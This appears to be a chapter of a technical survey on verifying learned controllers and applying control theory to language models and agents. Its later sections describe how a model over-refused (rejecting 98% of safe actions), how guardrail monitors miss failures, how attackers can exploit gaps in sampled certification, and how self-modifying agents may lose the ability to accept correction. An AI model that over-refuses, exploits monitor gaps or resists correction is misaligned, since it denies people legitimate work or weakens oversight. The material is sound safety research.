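An engineer could keep the car safe on wet roads by always assuming the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared of deceleration. On a dry road where the camera can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead, the filter would limit the car to 60 km/h, although 84 km/h would be safe. Measuring the road's grip would recover some of that speed, but the measurement would need an error bound of its own.

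Drivers and pilots may switch off a filter that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its developers therefore ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from these responses that Auto GCAS should wait to intervene until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

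A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot tries to drive straight to a goal behind a long, flat wall. The filter removes the part of its motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stops there. If somebody pushes it sideways, it returns to the same point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) deals with such resting points.

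Interventions cause distribution shift too, because they put the learned controller in situations its training rarely covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that braking along the planned path reduces this problem but cannot take a robot around an obstacle. The paper proposes training the controller on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so it can continue after a detour.

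### Guarantees with a probability

Since nobody can prove that a camera network's error always stays below 5 metres, engineers may use a bound that usually holds. Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a bound that new errors will exceed no more often than a chosen rate, provided the new cases resemble the recorded ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies it to warnings for test pilots and calibrates them on simulated flights, so the stated rate may not hold in real flights if the simulations don't match them closely.

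The theorem of Wabersich and Zeilinger requires the error bound to hold at every step for as long as the system runs, so a high probability that it holds for any single image is not enough. If the bound holds for 99.9% of images, it would fail on about 36 of the 36,000 images that a car processes in an hour at ten images a second.

Suppose instead that the bound holds throughout 99.9% of approaches to stationary obstacles. If the car meets one every 1,000 kilometres, the bound will fail about ten times in 10 million kilometres. A failure need not cause a crash, because the planner may brake early enough by itself. If the planner failed independently in 1% of approaches, both would fail together only once in 100 million kilometres. But if the planner and the filter use the same camera network, an overestimated distance affects both, and the rate of joint failures could be close to ten in 10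 million kilometres.

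## What can be proved about a feedback loop that contains a neural network?

A safety filter that constantly overrides a bad controller is a poor substitute for a good one, so some engineers try to prove that the learned controller itself stabilises the plant or keeps it out of danger. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function π, and the closed loop

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

is as fully specified as any textbook example. The difficulty is that a claim of stability covers infinitely many states, while a test covers one at a time.

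Engineers can bound how strongly the network reacts to its input, find a certificate for the whole loop, or compute a set that contains every state the loop can reach. All these methods need an equation for the plant and a mathematical description of how the plant's state determines the network's input. A camera provides no such description, so proofs about loops with cameras need extra assumptions.

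### Bounding the network's gain

The Lipschitz constant of a function e is the smallest number L for which

‖e(x₁) − e(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. Roughly, it is the function's steepest slope. Suppose a plant halves its deviation at each step, apart from a term e that a network has learned:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(x(t)), with e(0) = 0.

Because e(0) = 0, the size of e(x) is at most L|x|, so

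|x(t+1)| ≤ (0.5 + L)·|x(t)|.

The deviation therefore dies away whenever L is below 0.5. With L = 0.3, a deviation of 10 falls to 1.07 or less in ten steps.

This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem. A component's gain is the largest ratio of its output size to its input size. A loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because a signal then shrinks each time it goes round. In the example, a constant input of 1 would drive the plant's state to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the plant's gain is 2. The network's gain is at most L, and 2L < 1 again gives L < 0.5. Developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, provided they check that L stays below this limit.

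Schoellig and colleagues list Lipschitz bounds as one way to guarantee stability when a neural network models the plant. They list no intrinsic guarantee for controllers trained by trial and error without a plant model.

Computing L for a real network is hard, so engineers often bound it by multiplying the norms of the network's layers. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't stretch their inputs. Three layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which is far too large for the loop above.

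The network's true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the product of its layer norms, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first and third layers multiply one signal by 1.5 and another by 0.1, while the middle layer does the reverse. The network then multiplies the first signal by 1.5 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.225 and the second by only 0.015. Its true constant is therefore 0.225, which would satisfy the small-gain condition comfortably, but the product of the layer norms is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, 15 times too high. The gap tends to widen with depth, and ten layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of 58.

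### Describing the network more precisely

A Lipschitz constant also does not capture the direction of the network's output. Suppose e(x) in the same loop always lies between −0.9x and 0, so it never pushes the state further away. L may be as high as 0.9, and the small-gain test then fails. The loop is still stable, because it multiplies the deviation by a factor between −0.4 and 0.5 at each step.

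A quadratic constraint can express this extra knowledge. Here it is e·(e + 0.9x) ≤ 0. To use it, take V = x² as a candidate Lyapunov function and add a multiple λ of −e(e + 0.9x), which is never negative, to the change in V:

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ (0.5x + e)² − x² − λ·e(e + 0.9x).

With λ = 10/9, the right-hand side becomes −0.75x² − 0.11e². This is negative whenever x is not zero, so V always falls and the loop is stable.

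Integral quadratic constraints extend the idea to inequalities that hold when summed over time, so they can describe delays and other components with memory. For a network, the engineer can write constraints for each neuron, such as that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, then searches for a suitable V and all the multipliers at once. A similar program can compute a tighter Lipschitz constant for the whole network because it accounts for how the layers interact.

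The calculation needs a lot of computing power when the network has many neurons. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that semidefinite programs and several other exact methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

Engineers can also build a small Lipschitz constant into the network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) describes several ways to do this, the simplest of which is to divide each weight matrix by its norm during training. The designer then chooses the overall bound in advance, which restricts the functions the network can represent but makes it easier to analyse.

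### Learning a certificate

The quadratic V in the last example was easy to guess. A nonlinear plant with a neural controller may have no obvious candidate, so researchers train a second network to serve as V.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced an influential version of this method. Its algorithm starts with a standard linear controller and a random sample of states, then adjusts the controller and V together to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at those states. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas, then searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the sample and trains again. If it finds none, V certifies that the system converges from every state in a set called the region of attraction. *Survey on safe robot control via learning*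 (2025) reports that in some cases this set was 600% larger than the one guaranteed for the linear controller.

The solver can only check the conditions that researchers give it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the 2019 method did not force the learned controller to output the command that holds the plant at its target. The target might therefore not be an equilibrium, which made the guarantee of convergence unsound. Their controller outputs the right command at the target by construction.

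They also replaced the SMT solver with a program called α,β-CROWN. To show that V falls everywhere in a box of states, it has to show that

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

is positive there. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and combines these into a linear lower bound on F, whose minimum over the box is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the box is finished. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and tries again.

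Cutting helps because the straight lines fit better on smaller boxes. If a ReLU neuron's input v lies between −1 and 1, the best upper line is 0.5v + 0.5, which is too high by 0.5 at v = 0. If a cut separates negative inputs from positive ones, the neuron is exactly linear on each side. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. For a plant in continuous time, the program has to bound the rate of change of V instead, which is harder to do tightly because it involves products of several uncertain quantities.

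The same search works for barrier functions. The solver then checks that, under the learned controller, the margin h never shrinks faster than the barrier condition allows. This proves that the system stays in the set where h ≥ 0, but not that it converges to any point.

### How large a system can be certified

Li and colleagues tested their method on systems of increasing size:

| System | State variables | What they established | Solver time |
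|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) | 4 | Proof of convergence | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the state never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million simulated flights converged | No proof |

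"Convergence" here means that the state reaches a small set around the target, because the conditions can fail very close to the target. The older solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours for the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart-pole.

The size of the proved region matters as much as the number of variables, since a proof that covers only tiny disturbances has little practical use. For the cart-pole, the region's volume was about 330 times that of the best earlier result. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, every simulated flight converged, but a longer search could often still find states where V failed to decrease. Such states invalidate the certificate, but the controller may still be stable.

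The networks in this field are also small. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), the controller for a six-variable quadrotor has two layers of eight neurons, and its Lyapunov function uses a quadratic expression instead of a deep network.

Some recent methods exploit the fact that a certificate V built as a ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all these regions and checks them in parallel. Because V is linear on a region, its lowest value there is at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. Its gradient is also constant on each region, so checking that V falls only requires bounding the plant's equations.

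They illustrate this with the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

One example system is stable, but no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function. A neural network with eight neurons, used as a candidate Lyapunov function, divides the domain into 16 regions. A check finds violations of the Lyapunov conditions in ten of them, and these violations become new training examples for the network.

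Listing the regions was more than 150 times faster than with competing tools. In a test of an earlier version, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), the program verified an 80-neuron Lyapunov network in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN settled none of the properties in two hours. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such certificates is co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes a certificate, but no method can quickly confirm every valid one unless P = NP, which is an open question. Faster tools can therefore still take very long on some networks.

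Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) used a different kind of certificate for a quadrotor with ten variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, they trained a controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which any two paths of the system move closer together. If one path follows the desired flight, the others converge to it. Training took less than ten minutes and produced a verified region in all ten dimensions. Contraction is a stronger property than convergence to one point, so the difficulty of a proof depends on the choice of certificate and how the solver bounds it, as well as on the number of variables.

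Verification can handle much larger systems when they are made of many similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) covers a line of 50 vehicles, some of them automated. Checking a reduced set of vehicles took about 18 minutes, while the full procedure did not finish in four hours.

*SCORE* (2026) reports a certificate for a system with 500 variables, but the certificate is statistical. It relies on a guided search for the worst states and an estimate of how much worse the unseen states could be. The test system was also linear, and a standard eigenvalue calculation can directly determine the stability of a linear system of that size. The result shows that the search runs in high dimensions, but not that it gives reliable answers for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller.

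### Whether the equations match the plant

All these certificates concern the plant's equations, which are sometimes approximations chosen to make the problem easier to solve. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because solvers handle ReLU better than sines and cosines. A proof about that network applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

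Wei and colleagues include such a difference in the proof as a disturbance. They require V to fall under the worst disturbance of a stated size, except close to the target. For example, let dx/dt = −x + d, with |d| at most 0.1, and let V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = −x² + xd ≤ −|x|·(|x| − 0.1),

so V falls whenever |x| is above 0.1. The state need not settle at zero, but it ends up arbitrarily close to the range between −0.1 and 0.1. Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six systems, including the cart-pole and the six-variable quadrotor.

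### Computing every reachable state

A reachability tool needs no certificate. It starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the loop could reach one step later, then repeats the computation from the new set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe for the period covered.

The sets are overestimates, and the errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the controller sets u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The true range halves at each step. A naive tool computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two ranges as if x and u were unrelated. This ignores the link between state and input that makes feedback work. The tool's next range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps it is about −58 to 58, although the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

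Better tools keep that link by bounding the network's output, u, in terms of x. If they can show that u lies within 0.05 of −0.5x, the next range of x is −0.55 to 0.55, and later ranges approach −0.1 to 0.1.

The shape of the sets is another source of error. Suppose a system with two variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by 10%. A tool might enclose each rotated square in a new upright square. The width then grows by 27% per step, and after ten steps the square is 32 times as wide as the true set. Tools reduce this error by using more flexible shapes, or by dividing the initial set into small pieces and following each separately.

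The ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for loops with neural controllers every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, though not every tool attempted every benchmark:

| Task | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
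| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| The same, trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller initial set |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full initial set |

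The quadrotor has the most variables in the table, but the pole and the spacecraft proved harder. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to pass its sets through the network 500 times to cover ten seconds of motion. The successful tool, CORA, managed this only after shrinking each side of the initial set to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. For the spacecraft, the simulated paths looked stable, but CORA's computed sets grew uncontrollably.

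The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. The robot's second, robust controller was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, had to divide the initial set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robust one.

Small modelling choices can reverse a result. In a pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range in time. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model the controller as acting continuously. Under that assumption the same controller fails, and a simulation confirms this. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but the real controller would update at intervals, as the first three tools assumed.

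Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one became faster. For example, its time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

These proofs also cover only the stated period and scenario. The car-following result applies when the car ahead brakes in one particular way for five seconds. An engineer can extend such a result indefinitely if the computed set at some later time lies entirely inside the initial set, because the same argument then applies again from there. This doesn't work when the situation changes, for instance because the car ahead brakes harder.

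### When the controller receives images

The network in the car-following benchmark receives the exact distance to the car ahead. In a real car, that distance may come from a camera, and a proof then needs a substitute for the missing equation relating the system's state to the camera image.

One response is to treat the perception error as a bounded disturbance, as engineers do with errors in a plant model, but to let the bound grow with the deviation. Take the scalar loop from the start, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with the rule u = −0.9 times the estimated deviation. Suppose the estimate is off by at most 0.1 plus a fraction c of the true deviation. Then

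|x(t+1)| ≤ (0.3 + 0.9c)·|x(t)| + 0.09,

and the deviation ends up at or below 0.09/(0.7 − 0.9c), provided c is less than about 0.78. With c = 0.3, this limit is 0.21. With c = 0.7, it is 1.29. If the network misses the deviation completely and reports zero, then c = 1 and the proof fails, as it should, because the controller does nothing.

The bound has to come from test images, and extending it to untested states requires an assumption. Suppose engineers photograph an obstacle at half-metre intervals, and the network's estimate is never off by more than 0.2 metres. If the error can change by at most 0.4 metres per metre of distance, it is at most 0.3 metres between the test points, since every distance there is within 0.25 metres of a test. But the figure of 0.4 depends on the scene as well as the network, because something like a new shadow could change the error abruptly, so engineers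 cannot calculate it from the weights alone.

Researchers can instead train a second network to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022) for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The controller receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Their generator produces such images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, its heading, and two that represent other variation between images.

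Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs. A grid with 100 points per input would have 10⁸ points, compared with 10²⁵⁶ for the raw pixels. Existing reachability tools can cover the whole four-dimensional space. Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues also measured how well the generator captures the range of plausible images. Such a measurement is a statistical test on a finite collection of images. If that collection contains no wet runways, a high score is no evidence that the generator can produce reflections from standing water, and the proof may not cover them.

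## Do these methods carry over to language models and agents?

A language model poses a different problem from a camera. Its weights give exact equations for how it turns text into more text, but no formula predicts what a user will type next or what a website will return.

Control methods applied to a language model's internal computation can provide proofs, but it is uncertain what the quantities in those proofs mean. Methods applied to the loop between an agent and its surroundings address the consequences that matter, though so far they rely on tests rather than proofs.

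### A model as four nested loops

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a series of layers. The numbers that one layer hands to the next are called activations. After the last layer, a decoding rule picks the next token, the model adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. Along each of the four axes mentioned earlier, Amo Alonso and Pavone identify a state and an input:

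| Axis | State | Available input |
|---|---|---|
| Token | What remains of each earlier token's signal | How fast signals fade, and other design choices |
| Depth | The activations after each layer | A correction added to the activations |
| Generation | The text so far | A change to the rule that picks the next token |
| Interaction | All messages and results so far | A new prompt, example or other message |

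The loops are nested, since one exchange with a user takes many generation steps and each step takes a full pass through the layers.

Along the token sequence, each token produces a signal that later tokens can use. Multiplying the signal by 0.9 at every position leaves 12% of it after 20 positions. Any factor below 1 gives a stable system in which the signal gradually fades. Ordinary attention uses a factor close to 1, so the signal hardly fades. A system with a linear readout would need an infinitely large state to be equivalent to ordinary attention.

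The depth axis is the easiest to control because anyone who runs the model can read and change its activations directly. On the interaction axis, a user or a supervising program can only send a message and read the reply.

The generation loop also explains a known weakness of training. Developers usually train a model on text that people wrote, and replace each of its guesses with the correct token before it makes the next one. In use, the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that control engineers had the same problem when fitting models of plants. A model fitted to data recorded without feedback can predict those data well but perform poorly under the feedback it was meant for. Engineers have a theory of how to collect and use data with the loop closed, but Amo Alonso and Pavone know of nobody who has extended it to a system as large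 as a language model.

### What activation steering guarantees

*LiSeCo* (2024), short for Linear Semantic Control, acts on activations while the model writes. Its designers first fit a linear sensor to labelled examples, so that a chosen feature of the text, such as toxicity, has the reading

ζ = w·h + b,

where h is the activation and w and b are fitted numbers. They then choose an upper limit for the reading. If ζ is above the limit, the controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

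u = (ζ_max − ζ)·w / ‖w‖².

Suppose the limit is 5, and h = (2, 1), w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so the reading is 10. The correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2) and lowers the reading to 5. If the reading had been 4, the controller would have done nothing.

The controller is guaranteed to keep the corrected activation's reading within the limit at every layer where it acts, but this guarantee doesn't cover the text itself. A cruel sentence with a low reading passes unchanged, and later layers without a controller may restore what an earlier correction removed. *LiSeCo* therefore proves where the activations lie and uses experiments to test the effect on toxicity, sentiment and the language of the reply. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that the method made one model's text less negative without making it less natural. The same rule slowed a simulated robot's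 movements without lowering its success rate.

This controller corrects each layer separately. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) instead approximates each layer with its own linear equation, then uses standard optimal control to choose the corrections for all the layers together. These corrections are optimal for the approximation, so how well they work depends on how accurate it is near the activations that actually occur.

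Existing controllers also operate without coordination. For instance, a new prompt can change the target that an activation controller is steering towards. Control engineers have tools for coordinating fast loops nested inside slow ones, but according to Amo Alonso and Pavone, nobody has yet applied them to generative models.

### Measuring failure by its consequences

Most guardrails for language models classify a piece of text and block it if it looks harmful. But blocking an agent in the middle of a task may itself cause harm. If an agent steering a car towards an obstacle refuses to answer, the car crashes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, a guardrail designed like a safety filter, with a monitor and a recovery policy that supplies a better action.

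They define failure in the world and ignore what the text looks like. A failure margin ℓ(s) measures how far the true state s is from failure. In their driving test it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in their shopping test it is the budget minus the total cost of the cart. The agent never has direct access to s. It works from a latent state z, a numerical encoding of the recent text it has received and the actions it has taken. The value of a latent state is

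V(z) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ(s) that will ever occur.

The value function V comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but is computed over an agent's encoded history instead of positions and speeds. The latent safe set contains the states with V ≥ 0.

Suppose a cart holds items costing $40, $30, $25, $25, $25, $20, $15 and $5, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $40, so V = 50 − 40 = 10. If the agent removes the $5 item first, its other four removals can bring the total no lower than $60, so V falls to −10. That first removal would pass a check of the single step because it lowers the total, but it leaves the agent unable to meet the budget.

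ReGuard learns a function Q(z, a), the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Its training rule is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s₊) + γ·min{ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊)},

where a plus sign marks the next step. The discount γ, set to 0.99, makes repeated use of the rule settle on one answer. The sign of Q serves as the monitor, and the action with the highest Q is the recovery action, so a single network learns both. Pandya and colleagues started from a language model with one billion parameters and trained it by trial and error in a simulator, which took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving test. The trained guardrail needs no access to the agent's weights, so they could use it with agents of several sizes.

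### How well ReGuard worked

The simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. At every step the agent receives a written description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first experiment each recovery policy steered the whole way:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
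| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard worked from text alone but came within eight percentage points of a filter that knew the exact positions. Its monitor approved 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but recognised only 56% of those that led to failure. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed failures to the monitor overestimating what the recovery policy can do. GPT-5 recognised 92% of the dangerous actions, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 98% of the safe actions.

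When used as a filter over three open-source models, ReGuard gave the highest success rate each time. A guardrail that could only stop the agent had fewer failures, because it ended the simulation just before a crash, but it brought no more cars to the goal. Adding the recovery policy that had scored 81.9% on its own barely helped. The policy needed a monitor trained to hand over earlier, because this guardrail's monitor checked only whether the next step would cause a crash, and by then the crash was unavoidable.

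In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget. Without the extra training, the small model that ReGuard started from kept five within budget.

In another test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by a second language model. The guardrail received the correct steering action and had to phrase the advice persuasively. With a driver who followed only urgent advice, safe arrivals rose from 42.9% to 53.3%. In one example, the guardrail stressed the danger and wrote the action in capital letters. The failure margin depends only on where the car goes, so it would not discourage exaggeration.

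GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026, and the minimal setting gave GPT-5 little opportunity to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a current model could act as its own filter. ReGuard's base model is also small and old, so a newer one might make a better guardrail. The difference between training on real outcomes and training on judgements about text is more likely to hold for newer models. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee, though they note that statistical methods could add one after training.

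### A stack of ten layers

Perrier proposes a framework for all of AI alignment, the Alignment Control Stack. Its ten layers run from computer hardware, through a model's training and behaviour, to interactions between agents and the rules of society. Each layer has its own measurements and means of control, and a change in one can undo work in another. For example, badly chosen training data can defeat a good output filter.

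He illustrates how control theory could connect two layers with a linear model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w contains the model's weights, u is the training update, y is a single score such as toxicity, c is a known list of numbers, and ξ and v are noise. Standard theory gives a feedback rule for the weights and a Kalman filter, an observer that estimates the weights from the noisy score.

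The example is weak evidence that the approach would work. Developers already have the weights, so they don't need to estimate them. They lack a formula for how billions of weights together determine behaviour, but the example assumes one, c. The feedback rule as written also pushes the weights towards zero instead of towards values that would give the desired score.

The filter fails when there is more than one weight. If the score is w₁ + w₂ plus noise, the weights (3, −3) and (0, 0) have the same average score, so no observer can tell them apart. If the training noise affects each weight independently, w₁ − w₂ drifts without limit, and the equation for the filter's steady-state error has no solution.

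Perrier answers the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods by noting that control theory has many tools for uncertain systems and that even an approximate model can yield safety bounds. But an approximate model yields a safety bound only if its error can be bounded, and the linear example includes no error bound. The stack is more useful for showing where safeguards act and where they might interfere with one another.

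### A stability budget for agents

For agents that adjust a physical controller while it runs, Eslami and Yu treat stability as a budget. In a simplified form, the loop is stable if

γ > L·ρ + β·τ + ln(ν)/T.

The left side is the rate at which an energy function falls when the agent changes nothing. Adapting parameters at rate ρ lowers this rate by L·ρ, a total delay of τ seconds lowers it by β·τ, and switching controllers every T seconds on average lowers it by ln(ν)/T, where ν is the largest factor by which one switch can raise the energy. The full condition has further terms for agents that rewire the controller or revise its goals.

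In their stable example, γ is 0.609. Adaptation uses 0.120 of this, a delay of 0.03 seconds uses 0.075, and switching every four seconds uses 0.197, which leaves 0.217. Such a loop tolerates little delay, since with β = 2.5 a delay of about 0.24 seconds would use up all of γ by itself.

The switching term accounts for the risk that an agent destabilises the plant by switching too often between two controllers, even when each is stable on its own. Eslami and Yu prevent this with a gap between the switching thresholds. Suppose the agent switches one way when a score reaches 0.5 and back only when it reaches −0.5. If the score can change by at most 0.25 per second, at least four seconds pass between switches.

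Their general theorem has inconsistent assumptions. It requires an energy function that is positive whenever the controller's parameters or goals differ from zero, but that also decays to zero while those parameters and goals stay fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the parameters and goals are already zero. This can be fixed by making the energy depend on how far the plant and the agent's memory are from rest, and the same proof then shows that the plant and memory settle. But if an agent keeps adding to its notes, its memory never settles, so even the repaired theorem does not cover that agent.

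The simulations use plants with two variables and contain no language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that constants such as L may be hard to bound for a language model. They also set errors in interpreting language to zero.

### Keeping the language model out of the fast loop

Du and Chan place language models on a timescale of seconds to minutes, far too slow for the delay in that example. They favour having the model only set targets, limits or other parameters from time to time, while a conventional controller runs the plant between updates. A slow answer then counts as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, and control engineers know how to analyse both. Du and Chan treat a hallucination, a plausible but false output, as a disturbance, usually of limited size.

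A language model that is usually right may not be enough, since it can write 500 instead of 50. A stricter design lets the controller accept only values it can check. In the earlier wet-road example, a camera range of 48 metres allowed a top speed of 16.9 metres per second. If a language model misread a weather report and proposed 20, a controller that measured the road's grip itself would still drive at 16.9. A proposal that was too low would only make the trip slower.

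Across the systems that Du and Chan review, guarantees weaken as the model gains more direct control of the actuators. Engineers can fully verify controller code that a model writes in advance, but models that directly command a robot come with almost no formal guarantee. For models that supervise a lower-level controller, Du and Chan offer a template for a stability argument and call the lack of actual proofs the field's central open problem. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for an agent that answers email or edits software, because it has no certified inner controller to fall back on.

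### What counts as failure in an open-ended task?

A budget or the distance to an obstacle is easy to measure, but it is much less clear what the state or the failure margin would be for an agent that drafts contracts or advises patients. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator with reliable signals of failure, which many tasks lack, and that each trained guardrail covers only one fixed definition of failure.

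They suggest that the definition could come from written principles, from another model acting as judge, or from simulating what happens after an action. Their results show the risk of relying on a judge. In the driving test, two policies were trained the same way except for the source of the action labels. The policy trained on labels from a filter that knew the true state succeeded in 81.9% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the one trained on a language model's labels. A stronger judge might close much of this gap, but developers would then have to assure the judge as well.

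A more modest approach is to filter only actions whose effects can be counted. Even if nobody can define a bad contract numerically, a filter can limit how much an agent spends, how many files it deletes and how many messages it sends. Other safeguards would have to check the quality of the contract.

### Guarantees about a representation

When an agent computes a safe set from text, the set contains descriptions of situations, which may omit facts that affect safety. For example, if a shop's page leaves out a $7 delivery charge, a $48 cart appears to be within a $50 budget, although the customer will pay $55. If two situations produce exactly the same text, ReGuard must assign them the same value and recommend the same action, even when one requires the car to turn left and the other right. The steering law has a similar weakness, because its limit applies to the sensor's reading rather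 than to the quantity being measured.

In principle, the answer is to treat each description as a set of possible worlds and call it safe only if one plan works in all of them. Pandya and colleagues mention this approach but use a single estimate for simplicity. It requires a list of what a description might omit. Testers can measure how far off a car's distance estimate may be, but it is much harder to bound what a description of a web page might omit, and a filter that allowed for every conceivable omission would block most purchases.

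### Users who look for the gap

People who try to make a model misbehave search for its weakest point, which random disturbances rarely hit. Reachability theory can account for such an opponent, but ReGuard's equations average over what might happen next, so a positive value doesn't guarantee safety against a hostile user. Computing the worst case would be very hard because the vocabulary of ReGuard's base model has 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token messages.

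Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a method that samples conversations instead. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into Q cells and runs J random conversations, where

J ≥ max(Q, ln(δ/Q) / ln(1 − ε)).

The sample then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of including every cell that a random conversation reaches with probability ε or more. For ten cells, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, this takes 528 conversations. In one test, researchers gave the model Gemma3-4B five rounds of feedback on how formal its writing should be. The levels of formality they could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half the range.

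Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest of the range as certified unreachable, but sampling shows only that random attempts seldom reach it. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in any of the 528 conversations. A user who made 100,000 attempts would produce it about ten times, and a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts to produce it. The method is suitable for testing whether ordinary users can get the model to do what they want. To protect against attackers, developers can put firm limits on what the agent can do, so that even a successful manipulation has a bounded effect.

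### Agents that change themselves

An agent that passes every test today may later alter its own memory, training or rules. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that certifying such an agent's present behaviour does not certify it after such changes. They are particularly concerned that it may lose the ability to learn from correction, even without any intention to resist.

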